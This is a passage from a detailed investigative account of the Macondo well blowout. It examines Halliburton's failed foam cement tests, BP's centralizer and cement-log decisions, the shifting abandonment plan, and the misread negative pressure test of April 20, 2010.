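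Eight months after the blowout, Halliburton's lawyers gave a different account. They wrote that at 4:14 p.m. on April 19, about three hours before pumping began, Gagliano had received an automatic email notice that all the tests were "finished in lab". If so, the test took 38 hours. As evidence they supplied a one-page spreadsheet, which the commission's lawyers could not decipher, and Halliburton refused to provide a witness to explain it. The commission's lawyers neither accepted nor rejected the claim, but they pointed out that Halliburton had avoided saying that any of its engineers had read the result, or even knew of it, before the job.

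According to BSEE, Gagliano told Morel and BP's well site leaders on April 19 that the laboratory had also not finished measuring how quickly the final mixture gained strength, and BP went ahead anyway. Halliburton later said it had shared this kind of result with BP before the job, which is hard to reconcile with what Gagliano told BP.

BP first saw the April 18 foam result on April 26, six days after the blowout. It never received the April 13 result from Halliburton. BSEE found no evidence that BP or Halliburton had ever shared any stability results with Transocean's staff on the rig or in Houston, though Transocean's crew would be working above this cement.

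### How BP handled the laboratory data

When the commission made the tests public in October 2010, the Los Angeles Times' *Tests warned of cement problems before well's blowout* (2010) reported that both companies had been "aware" of results showing unstable cement. BP was aware only in the sense that its engineers had the February report in their email. The commission's lawyers found no sign that anyone at BP had questioned the figure. A BP representative told them, "I think we didn't appreciate the importance of the foam stability tests."

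The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found that BP did understand the importance of these tests and had specifically asked Gagliano for the results. The emails support both views to some extent. Morel knew that nitrogen could cause trouble and kept pressing for data, but his written complaints were about late strength tests. BP does not appear to have insisted on a foam test result before ordering the job to begin.

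Halliburton's reports had no pass mark or summary, which made a bad figure easier to overlook. The commission's lawyers thought a pass mark might have helped Halliburton's own staff as well as BP's. That seems right, since Halliburton did not redesign the slurry after the February failures either. The lawyers could not tell whether the people responsible for the design had missed the results or judged them acceptable.

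BP could not reasonably leave the interpretation of the cement tests to Halliburton. Under their contract, BP was to receive Halliburton's recommendations "as opinions only". BP's guidance to its drilling engineers stated that "reliance on service company expertise is unacceptable", and BP expected them to understand cement design themselves.

BP also had an in-house expert, Cunningham, who could have helped. On April 13 Morel asked him to review Halliburton's recommendations and its computer model of the job, and Cunningham corrected some of the model's inputs. The court therefore described him as having reviewed the recommendation. But the commission's lawyers found that the Macondo team had not asked him to look at the slurry recipe, and there is no sign that he saw the stability data that BP already had before the blowout. When he examined the recipe afterwards, he immediately raised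 several concerns and was surprised to find a defoamer in it.

BP already had reason to look more closely at Halliburton's cement. The cement around the 16-inch casing, higher in the well, had not set properly. Halliburton blamed contamination, and a BP engineer later remarked that cementing contractors typically do.

In 2007, BP had also hired Cemtech Consulting to review Halliburton's foamed cement job on another Gulf project, Na Kika. Cemtech found that the initial slurry was unstable, with "tendencies to stratify", and needed redesigning. It thought Halliburton's laboratory staff were good at running tests but had little experience of evaluating the data. It described the laboratory's reports as "difficult to evaluate; often incomplete", and said they arrived without the charts needed to check them. Cemtech concluded, in capitals, "LAB DATA SHOULD BE MANDATORY!" The commission's lawyers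 found no sign that BP had pressed Halliburton, or its own engineers in the Gulf, to improve.

The audit described the problem at Macondo three years before it occurred. A laboratory that measures well but interprets little depends on the engineer who receives its results. At Macondo that engineer was Gagliano, whom BP's engineers already doubted. On April 18 Morel complained to Hafle that Gagliano had "waited until the last minute" and left no time to adjust the slurry. BP had asked Halliburton to replace him, and Halliburton had apparently agreed. On the day of the blowout, BP's engineers were still emailing about "how to handle Jesse's interim performance." Nobody at BP checked his work more carefully in the meantime, although their doubts about him made this an obvious precaution.

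### Chevron's tests and Halliburton's objections

The leftover cement sank with the rig, so investigators could not test what Halliburton had pumped. The commission instead asked Chevron, which had a well-regarded cement laboratory in Houston, to test ingredients of the same kind supplied by Halliburton. Gardner (2010) reported in *Cement Testing Results* that none of Chevron's nine foam tests produced a stable foam.

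Because Halliburton would not explain its methods, Chevron tried several. It ran four tests without conditioning the slurry, one after conditioning it for 20 minutes, and four after conditioning it for three hours, as Halliburton had on April 18. In the last of these, the hardened foam ranged from 12.9 pounds per gallon at the top to 14.6 at the bottom. Chevron repeated the three-hour test with cement from the manufacturer, in case Halliburton's sample was at fault, but the result was no better. It had also planned to crush two-inch cubes of foamed cement to measure their strength, but abandoned the test because the cubes lost about half an inch of height while hardening.

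Halliburton objected that Chevron had used stock ingredients, while Halliburton's own laboratory had used the actual blend from the rig. The commission's lawyers replied that the ingredients had the same composition. Oilfield Testing & Consulting came closer to answering the objection in 2011 by testing a retained sample of the Macondo blend along with fresh materials. Bubbles broke out of every foam it made. The foam from the retained blend did not harden within 48 hours, but this proves little because experts had already warned that the old powder had probably degraded.

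Halliburton's other objections concerned its own tests. It dismissed the February results as preliminary work on a different mixture, done before anyone knew the final well conditions. The recipe changed only in the amount of retarder and a matching adjustment to the water. The commission's lawyers also replied that the mixture tested in February was the current design for the conditions BP then expected, and that when it failed, Halliburton should have told BP and changed it.

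Halliburton called the April 13 test "irrelevant", saying that the laboratory had used the wrong amount of cement and that BP knew about the problem. The commission's lawyers could not confirm the error from the document Halliburton cited, and the company declined to provide a witness. Morel did write on April 18 that an earlier test "had issues", but the lawyers took him to mean a strength test. Even if the laboratory made a mistake, Halliburton had only failed results on April 15, days before the job. It reran the test with longer conditioning. The lawyers thought it should have alerted BP and started on a new recipe immediately.

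Halliburton regarded the April 18 result as a pass. The densities at the top and bottom matched, and half a pound per gallon above the target is not obviously a "large" difference. But the laboratory may never have got the foam down to the target of 14.5 pounds per gallon, in which case API's advice was to redesign the slurry. The measurement may also have been imprecise. Gardner gives the figure in Halliburton's report as a specific gravity of 1.8. If the laboratory had rounded to one decimal place, the true density could have been anywhere from 14.6 to 15.4 pounds per gallon.

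The three hours of conditioning are another reason to doubt the result. Industry experts told the commission's lawyers that conditioning the slurry for that long favoured a good result, and the 2011 tests support this. When Oilfield Testing & Consulting conditioned the fresh slurry for 90 minutes, solids settled and free fluid appeared. After three hours neither happened, although bubbles still broke out. Halliburton argued that the conditioning time reflected the time needed to pump the cement. On the rig, though, the nitrogen is added before the cement travels down the well, so the cement is already foamed during that time.

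Neither outside laboratory repeated the April 18 test exactly, since both conditioned the slurry at 135°F and Halliburton had used 180°F. That difference is too small to make the April 18 result credible. The commission's lawyers counted twelve failed tests, three run by Halliburton and nine by Chevron, against one arguable pass, and concluded that the cement was "very likely unstable". Richard Vargo, a Halliburton cement expert, told the commission in November 2010, "I don't think at this point I would choose to run this slurry."

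Fred Bartlit, the commission's chief counsel, blamed Halliburton more than BP for going ahead with the cement job. In a letter to the commissioners quoted by WBUR (2010), he wrote that "Halliburton (and perhaps BP) should have considered redesigning the foam slurry". His "perhaps" is too lenient on BP, which had ordered the job without a successful stability test.

### What the court found about the cement

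By the time of the trial, Halliburton was defending the foam's stability only "somewhat half-heartedly", in the words of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana. Its main argument was that stability had not mattered. The judge agreed with the commission's lawyers that the cement was unstable, and went further than they had in explaining why, finding that the defoamer and the extra retarder had both caused nitrogen to break out of the foam. He blamed both companies, Halliburton for testing slowly and withholding results, and BP for pumping the cement despite knowing about both additives.

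The lawyers thought the foamed cement's instability might have contributed to the blowout. The judge found that it was "not a cause", because most of the cement had escaped through a break in the casing near the bottom and had never covered the oil and gas layers below the break. He thought foamed cement in the right place would probably have failed too, but he was not convinced that the ordinary cement inside the casing would also have failed.

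If he was right, a better slurry would have gone to the same wrong place. Sharing the test results could still have helped. A team from the service company Schlumberger was waiting on the rig with equipment for a cement bond log, which uses sound to check where cement has ended up. The court found that the log would have revealed the misplaced cement, and that BP's existing doubts about the job should have led it to run one. BP sent the team back to shore on the morning of April 20. A clear statement from Halliburton that the foam had failed three tests would have given BP one more reason to keep the team there, though BP already had several and had not acted on them.

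## Plans and risks the rig crew was not told about, April 12 to 20

BP's engineers had received results from only one of the failed foam tests, but they knew of other risks to the cement at the bottom of Macondo and had deliberately accepted most of them. After the mud losses in early April, they thought the biggest danger was cracking the rock again. To keep the pressure down, they gave up several of the usual safeguards for a good cement job.

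The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling counted twelve risk factors, including the foam. Five of the others were:

- a small volume of cement, about 60 barrels after foaming, which left little margin if mud contaminated some of it or it ended up in the wrong place
- a slow pumping rate of four barrels a minute or less, which made the cement less likely to push the mud out of its way
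- limited mud circulation beforehand: the crew pumped about 350 barrels to clean the hole, when bringing the mud at the bottom all the way back to the rig would have taken 2,760
- trouble converting the float valves, which stop cement flowing back up the casing: a tube props them open until the crew pumps mud fast enough to push it out, and the crew never sustained more than 4.3 barrels a minute when the valves needed about 6
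- few centralizers, so that the casing might not sit in the middle of the hole

No one at BP, onshore or on the rig, seems to have considered all these risks together or asked how likely the cement was to work given all of them. BP does not appear to have explained them to Transocean's crew either. The crew knew some of the facts, since it ran the pumps during the float valve trouble, but Transocean did not know that Halliburton had recommended more centralizers. A representative of a major oil company told the commission's lawyers that, with so many risk factors, his company would not have counted the cement outside the casing as a barrier even after a successful negative pressure test.

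### Six centralizers or 21

If the casing lies close to one side of the hole, cement flows up the wide side and can leave a strip of mud on the narrow side. Engineers call this channeling, and oil and gas can escape along the strip. BP's January 2010 plan called for at least 11 centralizers on the last string of casing. On March 31 Morel asked Weatherford for "7-10". Weatherford had six in stock and needed up to ten days to make more. There was still time to order more, but Morel did not, and the team decided that six would do.

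Halliburton used a computer model called OptiCem to predict how cement would flow around the casing. On April 14 Gagliano ran it assuming the pipe would be well centred, and it predicted no significant channeling. BP relied on this result when it chose the casing design. The next day BP gave him measurements of the hole's actual width. He ran the model again with six centralizers, and it predicted channeling.

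Gagliano warned Brett Cocales and Gregg Walz, who led BP's drilling engineers. They took the warning seriously, but mostly because they were worried about the pressure on the rock. Mud left in a channel takes up room, so the cement rises higher outside the casing and presses harder on the rock below. They do not seem to have been directly concerned that oil and gas might get past the cement. Guide was out of the office, so Walz got approval from Sims, by then Guide's superior, to fly more centralizers to the rig.

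Gagliano then ran the model with 10 centralizers, which reduced the channeling, and with 21, which reduced it further. These runs presumably produced the two versions of Halliburton's *Production Casing Design Report* (2010) from that day. The 3:30 p.m. copy labels the risk of gas flow "moderate", and the 6:12 p.m. copy labels it "minor". Morel, who was visiting the rig and did not know about the planned flight, replied that it was too late to get more centralizers. In the emails between Morel and Gagliano (2010), Morel hoped that, in a vertical hole, "the pipe stays centralized due to gravity".

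Gagliano later testified that he had recommended 21 centralizers. According to the Houston Chronicle's *BP engineer defends decision on cement job* (2019), Cocales countered that 21 was the six on the rig plus the 15 that BP could get there quickly. Cocales was probably right about where the number came from, since 15 was the most that one helicopter could carry. Even so, Gagliano had warned BP that six were too few.

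The helicopter landed with the new centralizers early on April 16. They were a type that slips over the casing and is held in place by separate collars, which were on a boat that would arrive in time. BP's engineers had expected one-piece centralizers, although Weatherford had sent them drawings of the slip-on type. Guide reversed Walz's decision to use them. He wrote that the collars tended to come off, that a loose centralizer could jam the casing on its way down, and that fitting the centralizers would take ten hours. Walz and Sims agreed.

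Guide had some reason for concern, because BP had recently had problems with centralizers of this design. But BP had flown out a Weatherford technician to oversee the installation, and nobody asked him how likely the centralizers were to jam. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) later concluded that the team had "erroneously believed that they had received the wrong centralizers".

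The engineers thought the worst result of using six centralizers would be a squeeze job, a repair in which the crew makes holes in the casing and forces more cement through them. Neither they nor Halliburton seems to have considered that using six might make a blowout more likely. One BP engineer wrote to a colleague, "who cares, it's done, end of story, [we] will probably be fine".

BP did not tell its contractors about the reversal. The Weatherford technician found out by asking, hours after the installation was due. No one had cancelled one of his installations before, and he was concerned enough to call his supervisor. The supervisor told him, "Third party, we do what the company man requests." Nobody at Weatherford raised the matter with BP.

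Nathaniel Chaisson, a Halliburton engineer on the rig, learned of the decision by chance and told a cementer, Vincent Tabler, who told Gagliano. Gagliano emailed BP to confirm the number and ask whether he should run the model again, but nobody answered.

### The April 18 model report

Gagliano ran the model anyway. Halliburton's report has a creation time of 11:25 a.m. on April 18, eight hours after the crew started lowering the casing. He emailed it to BP at 9 p.m., attached to the latest cementing procedures. By then, adding centralizers would have meant pulling the casing back up.

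The model predicted channeling, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill* (2010) quotes the report's warning that "this well is considered to have a severe gas flow problem". But these findings were hard to find in the 33-page report. The gas flow warning was on page 18, and the channeling appeared on page 23 as unexplained jagged lines on a diagram of the well. Halliburton staff later told the commission's lawyers that the diagram's green areas meant channeling. The Los Angeles Times reported that a federal investigator, David Dykes, asked Gagliano at a hearing whether the gas flow warning was clear enough.

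A short summary would have helped here, as it would have with Halliburton's laboratory reports. But BP had another source besides page 23, because Gagliano spoke to Walz about channeling on the morning of April 19, and Walz spoke to Guide. The crew did not start pumping cement until that evening. Gagliano testified that he got no response from BP to his April 18 warning, but he may have meant only that nobody wrote back or told him of a decision.

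His warning was also mild. He testified that using fewer centralizers "increased risk" but would not call it unsafe, and he told congressional investigators that he "did not think there would be a well control issue". Oil & Gas Journal reported that Halliburton's Tom Roth later said the predicted channeling had not caused alarm. A BP engineer who listened carefully to Halliburton would have learned that the cement job might need repair, but not that the rig was in danger.

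BP has defended its decision by questioning the model. Gagliano had assumed seven centralizers instead of six and spaced them evenly, while Morel had placed them where he thought they would do the most good. Gagliano had also used the wrong pressure for the reservoir. The commission's lawyers accepted that these errors made the output unreliable. But BP had not given Gagliano updated figures, and it never asked for a run with the actual placement. It had also relied on the April 14 run when the result was favourable, even though it knew that run used incomplete data.

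Gagliano testified in 2013 that he had tried six centralizers in different positions and "nothing would take care of the channeling", HuffPost (2013) reported. Halliburton had made a similar claim earlier but gave the commission's lawyers no corrected results, so the lawyers suspected that the results were unfavourable. According to gCaptain's *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, Halliburton simulations that were later deleted indicated that 21 centralizers would have been no better than six.

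BP's investigators thought that using only six centralizers probably did not cause the cement to fail. The commission's lawyers said only that it increased the risk. Even if BP was right, its engineers had a forecast of a poor cement job before the crew pumped the cement. They could easily have told the crew to trust it less.

### Why BP did not run a cement log

BP could have checked part of the forecast with a cement evaluation log. Its internal rules called for cement to reach 1,000 feet above the oil and gas unless BP confirmed the cement's height with a proven technique such as a log. At Macondo, BP planned for about 500 feet, the federal minimum, to limit the pressure on the rock. BP's investigators found that the team had not fully followed the intent of the rules, and that a formal risk assessment might have led the team to run a log.

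BP's team used a decision tree that Hafle had drawn up on April 15. Under it, BP would not need a cement evaluation log if as much mud came back during the cement job as the crew pumped in, which engineers call full returns. Full returns showed that the cement had not leaked into the rock, but they gave little or no information about where it had gone, whether it had left channels or whether the foam had stayed stable.

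BP's engineers were also reassured by lift pressure, the rise in pump pressure as heavy cement reaches the bottom of the casing and starts up the outside. At Macondo the cement and mud weighed almost the same, so the rise was only about 100 psi, which one expert called "nearly unreadable".

At 7:30 a.m. on April 20, BP discussed the cement job with its contractors by phone and decided to send the Schlumberger logging team home. The full service would have cost about $128,000. Skipping it also saved about eight hours of rig time, worth roughly $330,000 at $1 million a day. Later that day, a BP engineer preparing for the next stage of the well asked Morel for the log data and was surprised to learn there was none.

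Most operators would have waited until the completion stage to run a log, partly because cement can take more than 48 hours to harden fully. A log could not have examined the cement inside the bottom of the casing. The commission's lawyers acknowledged both points but thought BP should have run one in this case, because the cement job was difficult and the crew was about to depend on the cement.

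Gagliano was present when BP discussed its criteria for the bond log, but he did not point out that full returns could not reveal channeling. He later testified that he would have recommended a log because of the small number of centralizers. Asked why he had not, he said that Halliburton did not recommend bond logs and that he "was never asked". Chaisson suggested circulating more mud before the job, but a BP well site leader told him that the crew would pump less, and he seems not to have pursued the suggestion.

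After the job, Chaisson emailed Gagliano that "it went well". He later explained that it had been successful "on the surface" and that he could not be sure the cement had sealed the well. Halliburton maintained that BP, as the operator, had to judge what the indicators meant. BP said it had relied on Halliburton to raise any concerns about the cement. Each company therefore had a reason to treat the other's silence as reassurance. BP had the final say, but Halliburton knew more about cement than BP and should have told it, unprompted, what full returns could not show.

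### BP's April reorganisation

Walz ordered the centralizers with Sims's approval, but within a day Guide cancelled them, and Sims approved that too. BP's reorganisation at the start of April had made it less clear who could settle such questions. Until then, Guide in operations and Sims in engineering had both reported to Ian Little. Afterwards, Guide reported to Sims, who had moved to operations. Walz, who was new to the well, took over Sims's engineering job and reported to a different manager, John Sprague. A dispute between operations and engineering could now go as high as Pat O'Bryan, BP's head of drilling and completions for the Gulf.

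On April 17 Guide complained to Sims that there had been so many last-minute changes that the well site leaders felt they were "flying by the seat of our pants". He blamed "paranoia from engineering leadership" and asked, "What is my authority?" Sims replied that he had to leave for dance practice and would talk that afternoon. He told Guide that nothing had really changed, that Guide made the operational decisions, and that Sims or Sprague would step in if Guide and Walz could not agree on an engineering question. Guide later said that this was exactly what concerned him.

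Sims has said that he took the email as passing frustration, and Guide's messages later that day support him. The reorganisation cannot explain all of the friction between the two men, because they had also been quarrelling in March, before it happened. But the confusion about responsibility went beyond them. Hafle told BP's investigators that he had no idea who was accountable for making sure the team followed BP's drilling safety standards. Sims described the arrangement as more like "we are all accountable". So in practice, no particular person had to collect the risks of the cement job and explain them to the rig crew.

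### The changing abandonment procedure

Many of the changes Guide complained about concerned the final days of the job. On April 12 a BP well site leader, Murry Sepulvado, asked Morel for the upcoming procedures because people on the rig were "in the dark". Morel sent a draft that day, and the plan then kept changing until the morning of the blowout:

| Date | Sent to | Planned order of work | Negative pressure test |
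| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 12 | BP well site leaders | Lockdown sleeve, then a cement plug 933 feet below the seabed | Missing |
| April 14 | BP well site leader | Plug 3,300 feet below the seabed, then sleeve | After the plug, so it would not have tested the cement at the bottom |
| April 15 | BP staff and M-I SWACO | Replace mud with seawater, then plug, then sleeve | Before the seawater |
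| April 16 | Federal regulator | Much the same | Wording unclear, apparently before the seawater |
| April 16 | Transocean crew | One-page summary | Missing |
| April 20 | BP well site leaders and onshore team | Seawater, then plug, then sleeve | Partway through the change to seawater |

The lockdown sleeve, a device that locks the top of the casing in place, was the reason for much of this. BP had first planned to have a later rig install it, but using the Deepwater Horizon would save more than $2 million. By April 14 the engineers had decided to install the sleeve last so that other work would not damage it. Setting it took 100,000 pounds of force, which they planned to supply by hanging about 3,000 feet of drill pipe beneath it. The cement plug therefore had to go deeper to leave room for the pipe. The engineers also wanted to set the plug in seawater, so the crew would first have to remove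 3,300 feet of mud from the well.

This is why the well became so badly underbalanced, and BP could have avoided it. At two other wells it had used drill collars, a heavier pipe that needed much less room, and it had some on the Deepwater Horizon by April 17. When Morel asked his colleagues about setting the plug deep in seawater, Hafle answered, "Seems ok to me." The commission's lawyers found no evidence of a formal risk analysis of the changes.

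BP's formal review for changes covered departures from the approved well plan, but not procedures such as the abandonment plan. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP's usual planning reviews did not cover it either, and that BP could revise it through "Ops Notes", short emails that needed no formal approval.

After the regulator approved the plan on April 16, Morel realised that a test before the crew removed the mud would not stress the well enough. By most accounts, the engineers then planned two tests, one before and one during the change to seawater. Guide decided on a single test, though he has said there was never a plan for more. On the morning of April 20, the crew asked Guide how to run the test, and he said he would check with the engineers. Morel sent the final Ops Note about three hours later, and the crew first saw the procedure at its 11 a.m. meeting.

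The plan surprised even some people within BP. Hafle, who had been on vacation, phoned Kaluza that afternoon because the Ops Note differed from what the regulator had approved. Kaluza woke Morel to ask why. According to notes of his interview with BP, Kaluza later said, "The team in town wanted to do something different."

The Transocean crew had even less information. BP had not included Transocean in its discussions of the plan, and the one-page "Forward Plan" that a well site leader sent the crew on April 16 did not mention the negative pressure test. The Chemical Safety Board thought this might have been an oversight. Transocean's senior manager on the rig noticed the omission and told BP that his own policy was to run the test before replacing mud with seawater. The crew still tested the well, but BP never sent a corrected plan. At about 3 p.m. on April 20, a drilling fluids specialist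 from M-I SWACO gave the crew written steps for the displacement and the test, without any analysis of the hazards.

Transocean's policies called for written Standing Instructions to the Driller, which rig managers were to prepare with BP's representative and give to the driller at the start of each shift. These were supposed to describe the well's hazards for the next 12 hours. In an April 14 advisory issued after the Sedco 711 near miss, Transocean said the instructions should highlight when a well was underbalanced with one barrier left. Such instructions could have given Revette the warning that had not reached him from the North Sea or from BP's engineers, but the board found no evidence that anyone on the Deepwater Horizon was using them as the policies intended.

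Transocean also required written procedures for 106 key operations, including negative pressure tests. The only negative pressure test procedure the board could find for this rig was generic and did not cover the arrangement at Macondo. The rig's procedure for replacing the mud in the riser with seawater listed hazards such as slipping on spilled mud, but did not mention a kick or a blowout.

BP later described its test instructions as "broad, operational guidelines" and said it had expected the crew to follow its usual practice. Transocean said BP should have written the procedure and analysed the hazards. In the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Macondo Contractor/Operator Gaps Identified by CSB*, Mary Beth Mulcahy, an investigator for the board, traced such gaps to how the offshore industry divides its work. She explained that a refinery's owner usually designs and runs the plant, while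 offshore the operator plans the well and a drilling contractor does most of the work. That makes a written plan more important, because the crew cannot be expected to know what worried the engineers who wrote it.

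## The negative pressure test on April 20

The negative pressure test was the only check on the cement at the bottom of the well before the crew removed the rest of the mud. The test and its preparations lasted from about 3 p.m. to 8 p.m. on April 20. The readings showed that oil and gas could get into the well, but the BP and Transocean men who ran the test concluded that the well was sealed.

### How the test works

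Late that morning, the crew had run a positive pressure test, raising the pressure inside the casing to 2,700 psi for 30 minutes. The casing held, but a rubber plug from the cement job sat on top of the float valves, so the extra pressure never reached the cement below.

For the negative test, the crew lowered drill pipe to 8,367 feet and pumped seawater down it, pushing the mud above that depth up into the riser. They then closed the annular preventer, a rubber ring in the blowout preventer that squeezes around the drill pipe and keeps the weight of the mud in the riser off the well. The well now had only seawater above 8,367 feet, as it would after the rig left. This lowered the pressure by about 2,350 psi, as calculated earlier.

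Next, the crew opens a valve at the top and lets fluid out, which drillers call bleeding, until the pressure falls to zero. If the well is sealed, the pressure stays at zero after the crew closes the valve, and nothing flows out when the valve is open. At the civil trial, Calvin Barnhill, an expert witness for Transocean, testified that "the tie goes to the failed test," meaning that even an inconclusive result counts as a failure.

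The crew can measure the pressure on the drill pipe or on the kill line, a pipe that runs down the outside of the riser and enters the blowout preventer below the closed ring. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill compared the pipes to straws in the same glass of water. Jimmy Harrell, Transocean's senior manager on the rig, explained in testimony reprinted in *Appendix G*, a collection of test instructions that BSEE published, that with seawater in both pipes, "either one would be seeing the same pressure".

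A rough calculation gives the pressure that the crew should have expected if the cement had failed. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council put the reservoir pressure at 11,892 psi at a depth of 18,212 feet. During the test, two columns of fluid pushed back:

- seawater down to 8,367 feet: 0.052 × 8.6 × 8,367, or about 3,740 psi
- mud for the remaining 9,845 feet: 0.052 × 14.0 × 9,845, or about 7,170 psi

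Together they come to 10,910 psi, about 980 psi less than the reservoir pressure. If nothing sealed the bottom of the well, a gauge at the top of the drill pipe would show that difference. Some of the layers had a higher pressure for their depth. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council give a range of pressures equivalent to mud weighing 12.6 to 13.1 pounds per gallon, and the higher figure would produce a reading of about 1,500 psi at the same depth. Oil entering the well would also raise the reading, because oil is lighter than the mud it replaces.

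A sealed well would show zero pressure, and an unsealed one about 1,000 to 1,500 psi. The crew saw 1,400 psi. The commission's lawyers quote BP's investigators, who found that this pressure best matched a layer called M56A, connected to the drill pipe through failed cement both outside and inside the casing.

### The leftover spacer

Crews pump a buffer fluid called spacer between mud and seawater to stop them mixing. After the mud losses in early April, M-I SWACO had prepared two batches of lost circulation material, a thick fluid that plugs cracks in rock. Both were still on the rig, and BP decided to combine them and use them as spacer. The commission's lawyers found no evidence that anyone in the industry had used or tested such a mixture as spacer before.

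They found no operational reason for the choice either. BP would otherwise have had to ship the unused material to shore and dispose of it as hazardous waste, but BP and M-I SWACO reasoned that the crew could legally dump it overboard once it had been through the well. This also explains why the crew pumped 454 barrels of spacer when about 200 are normally enough, although BP's investigators count 30 of the 454 as fresh water.

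The fluid could interfere with the test in two ways. It weighed 16 pounds per gallon, almost twice as much as seawater, so it could sink back through the seawater that was supposed to push it up past the blowout preventer. It was also designed to clog narrow gaps.

On April 16, M-I SWACO warned BP's engineers, including Morel and Hafle, by email that the material might "set up", or congeal, in "small restrictions" in the tools on the drill pipe and clog them. But it also wrote that it did not expect any restriction to cause this, and BP's investigators cite testimony that M-I SWACO recommended the material as suitable. An engineer could reasonably have read the email as approval with a caveat. One BP well site leader said that the team on shore had supposedly tested the mixture, but BP later found no evidence of a test.

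The caveat, which BP's engineers knew about, does not seem to have reached the men who ran the negative pressure test on the rig. Notes of Kaluza's interviews with BP suggest that he did not realise the spacer could confuse the result, and he apparently never examined it himself.

### The readings

The table uses the figures of the commission's lawyers. Those in the *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* differ by 50 psi or less.

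| Time (p.m.) | What the crew did | What it should have seen in a sealed well | What it saw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4:53 | Stopped pumping and closed the annular preventer | About 1,610 psi on the drill pipe | 2,325 psi |
| 4:55 | Bled the drill pipe to 1,250 psi to match the kill line, then opened the kill line to the well | Both steady at 1,250 psi | Drill pipe up to 1,400 psi, kill line down to 645 psi |
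| 4:58 | Bled the drill pipe | A fall to 0, then no change | A fall to 260 psi, then a rise to 1,262 psi |
| 5:26 | Bled the drill pipe again | 3 to 5 barrels of fluid, then 0 psi | 15 barrels, a fall to 0, then a rise to 773 psi |
| 5:53 | Bled the well through the kill line | A fall to 0, then no change | 3 to 15 barrels, then a rise to 1,400 psi on the drill pipe |
| About 7:15 | Watched the open kill line for 30 minutes | No flow, and 0 psi on both pipes | No flow and 0 psi on the kill line, 1,400 psi on the drill pipe |

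The first reading was high because of the spacer. The extra 715 psi is about what 1,860 feet of spacer would add if it stood in the well in place of seawater, which suggests that some of it was below the preventer. John Smith, an independent expert, estimated that the spacer reached at least 1,830 feet below the seabed. Heavy fluid on the kill line side would also explain why the two gauges moved apart at 4:55. The crew thought it had pushed all of the spacer above the preventer, and BP later calculated that the spacer would have cleared it by 12 feet if none had sunk.

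The crew could have started again without knowing any of this, by opening the ring, pumping more seawater until the spacer was out of the way, and closing the ring again. The commission's lawyers call this a simple precaution that would have taken time, and the crew passed it up repeatedly that afternoon.

At about 5:10, the men noticed that the fluid in the riser was dropping. Spacer was leaking past the rubber ring into the well. Harrell told the crew to squeeze the ring tighter, and Wyman Wheeler, the day-shift toolpusher, refilled the riser. The level then held steady. The leak could have explained the earlier trouble in bringing the pressure down to zero, but it could not explain any trouble after this point, which makes the next two readings much more serious.

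The 15 barrels that came back at 5:26 were a clear warning. A closed well returns only the small amount of fluid that pressure has squeezed into it. During that morning's positive test, about 6.5 barrels had raised the pressure by 2,500 psi, so lowering it by 1,200 psi should have released about three barrels. BP's investigators later calculated 3.5, and concluded that oil and gas probably first entered the well during this bleed. The crew had the morning's figures, but there is no sign that anyone used them to predict how much fluid should come back. The pressure then rose to 773 psi and was still rising when the crew reopened the valve.

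Shortly before 6 p.m., Kaluza told the crew to bleed the well through the kill line. A witness remembered him saying, "Let's open the kill line and see what happens." Water was still spurting out when the crew closed the valve. Over the next 30 to 40 minutes, the drill pipe pressure climbed to 1,400 psi and stayed there. Smith called this a "conclusive failure".

Vidrine, who was taking over from Kaluza, then insisted on a new test on the kill line. He said BP's permit specified the kill line. The commission's lawyers doubted that this was his only reason, since the crew had already run the first test on the drill pipe despite the permit. Randy Ezell, Transocean's senior toolpusher, testified that Vidrine "wasn't happy with the results". If so, Vidrine was right to want a second measurement. But the kill line showed zero while the drill pipe, connected to the same well, still showed 1,400.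 He and the others accepted the kill line reading, which was the result they hoped for, and at 7:55 BP's well site leaders declared the test a success.

### Why the kill line showed nothing

Something must have stopped the pressure in the well from reaching the kill line gauge, and the judge in the civil trial thought it was probably the spacer. BP's investigators calculated that the earlier bleed through the kill line could have drawn at least three barrels of spacer into the line, enough to fill about 150 feet. This spacer could have blocked the remaining pressure without forming a solid plug, because the weight of the spacer in the well below the preventer would already have offset much of the pressure. Smith estimated that the spacer in the line needed to hold back only another 100 to 200 psi.

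There is some evidence against a plug. In late May, workers cut the kill line while preparing to pump mud into the well, and BP reported no blockage at the cut or during the pumping. But this was five weeks after the test, and a soft plug could have moved by then.

The other explanations also have problems. BP suggested someone had left a valve closed, but the crew had used that valve minutes earlier, so someone would have had to close it and forget almost at once. Transocean thought mud remained in the line. Smith disagreed because the volumes pumped and the pressures afterwards indicated that seawater had filled it. Guide and Morel suggested gas had formed hydrates, an ice-like solid, but there is no evidence that gas had reached the preventer by then.

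The spacer is the most likely cause of the blockage in the kill line, although the commission's lawyers were right to leave the question open. The cause makes little difference to how the crew should have read the test, because the drill pipe gauge was still working.

### The "bladder effect"

The men in the driller's cabin noticed the 1,400 psi and discussed it at length. According to the BP witnesses, Anderson, the night toolpusher, said that the heavy mud in the riser was pressing on the rubber ring, which passed the pressure into the well below and up the drill pipe. This explanation became known as the "bladder effect". Anderson reportedly told Kaluza and Vidrine that "this happens all the time", and Revette, the driller, said he had seen it too.

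The 1,400 psi reading may have made the idea sound plausible. About 5,000 feet of mud in the riser exerts more pressure than the same height of seawater, by 0.052 × (14.0 − 8.6) × 5,000, or about 1,400 psi. If the mud had been free to press on the well, the drill pipe pressure would have been about that high. Nobody knows whether anyone in the cabin made this comparison.

But the ring was there to prevent this, and after the crew tightened it, the level in the riser held steady. Rubber can flex a little and squeeze the fluid beneath it, but releasing a few barrels would have permanently removed any pressure this caused. The crew had bled off more than that, and the pressure returned each time. The theory also failed to explain why the kill line, which opened into the well beneath the same ring, did not show the same 1,400 psi.

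Every industry expert the commission's lawyers consulted agreed that no such effect exists, and neither BP nor Transocean defended the idea at trial. According to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, the industry does use the term, but for something unrelated.

Kaluza still believed in the theory after the blowout. Five days later, he emailed BP managers a detailed explanation of how the effect could have produced the reading. Pat O'Bryan, BP's head of drilling and completions for the Gulf, replied with more than 500 question marks.

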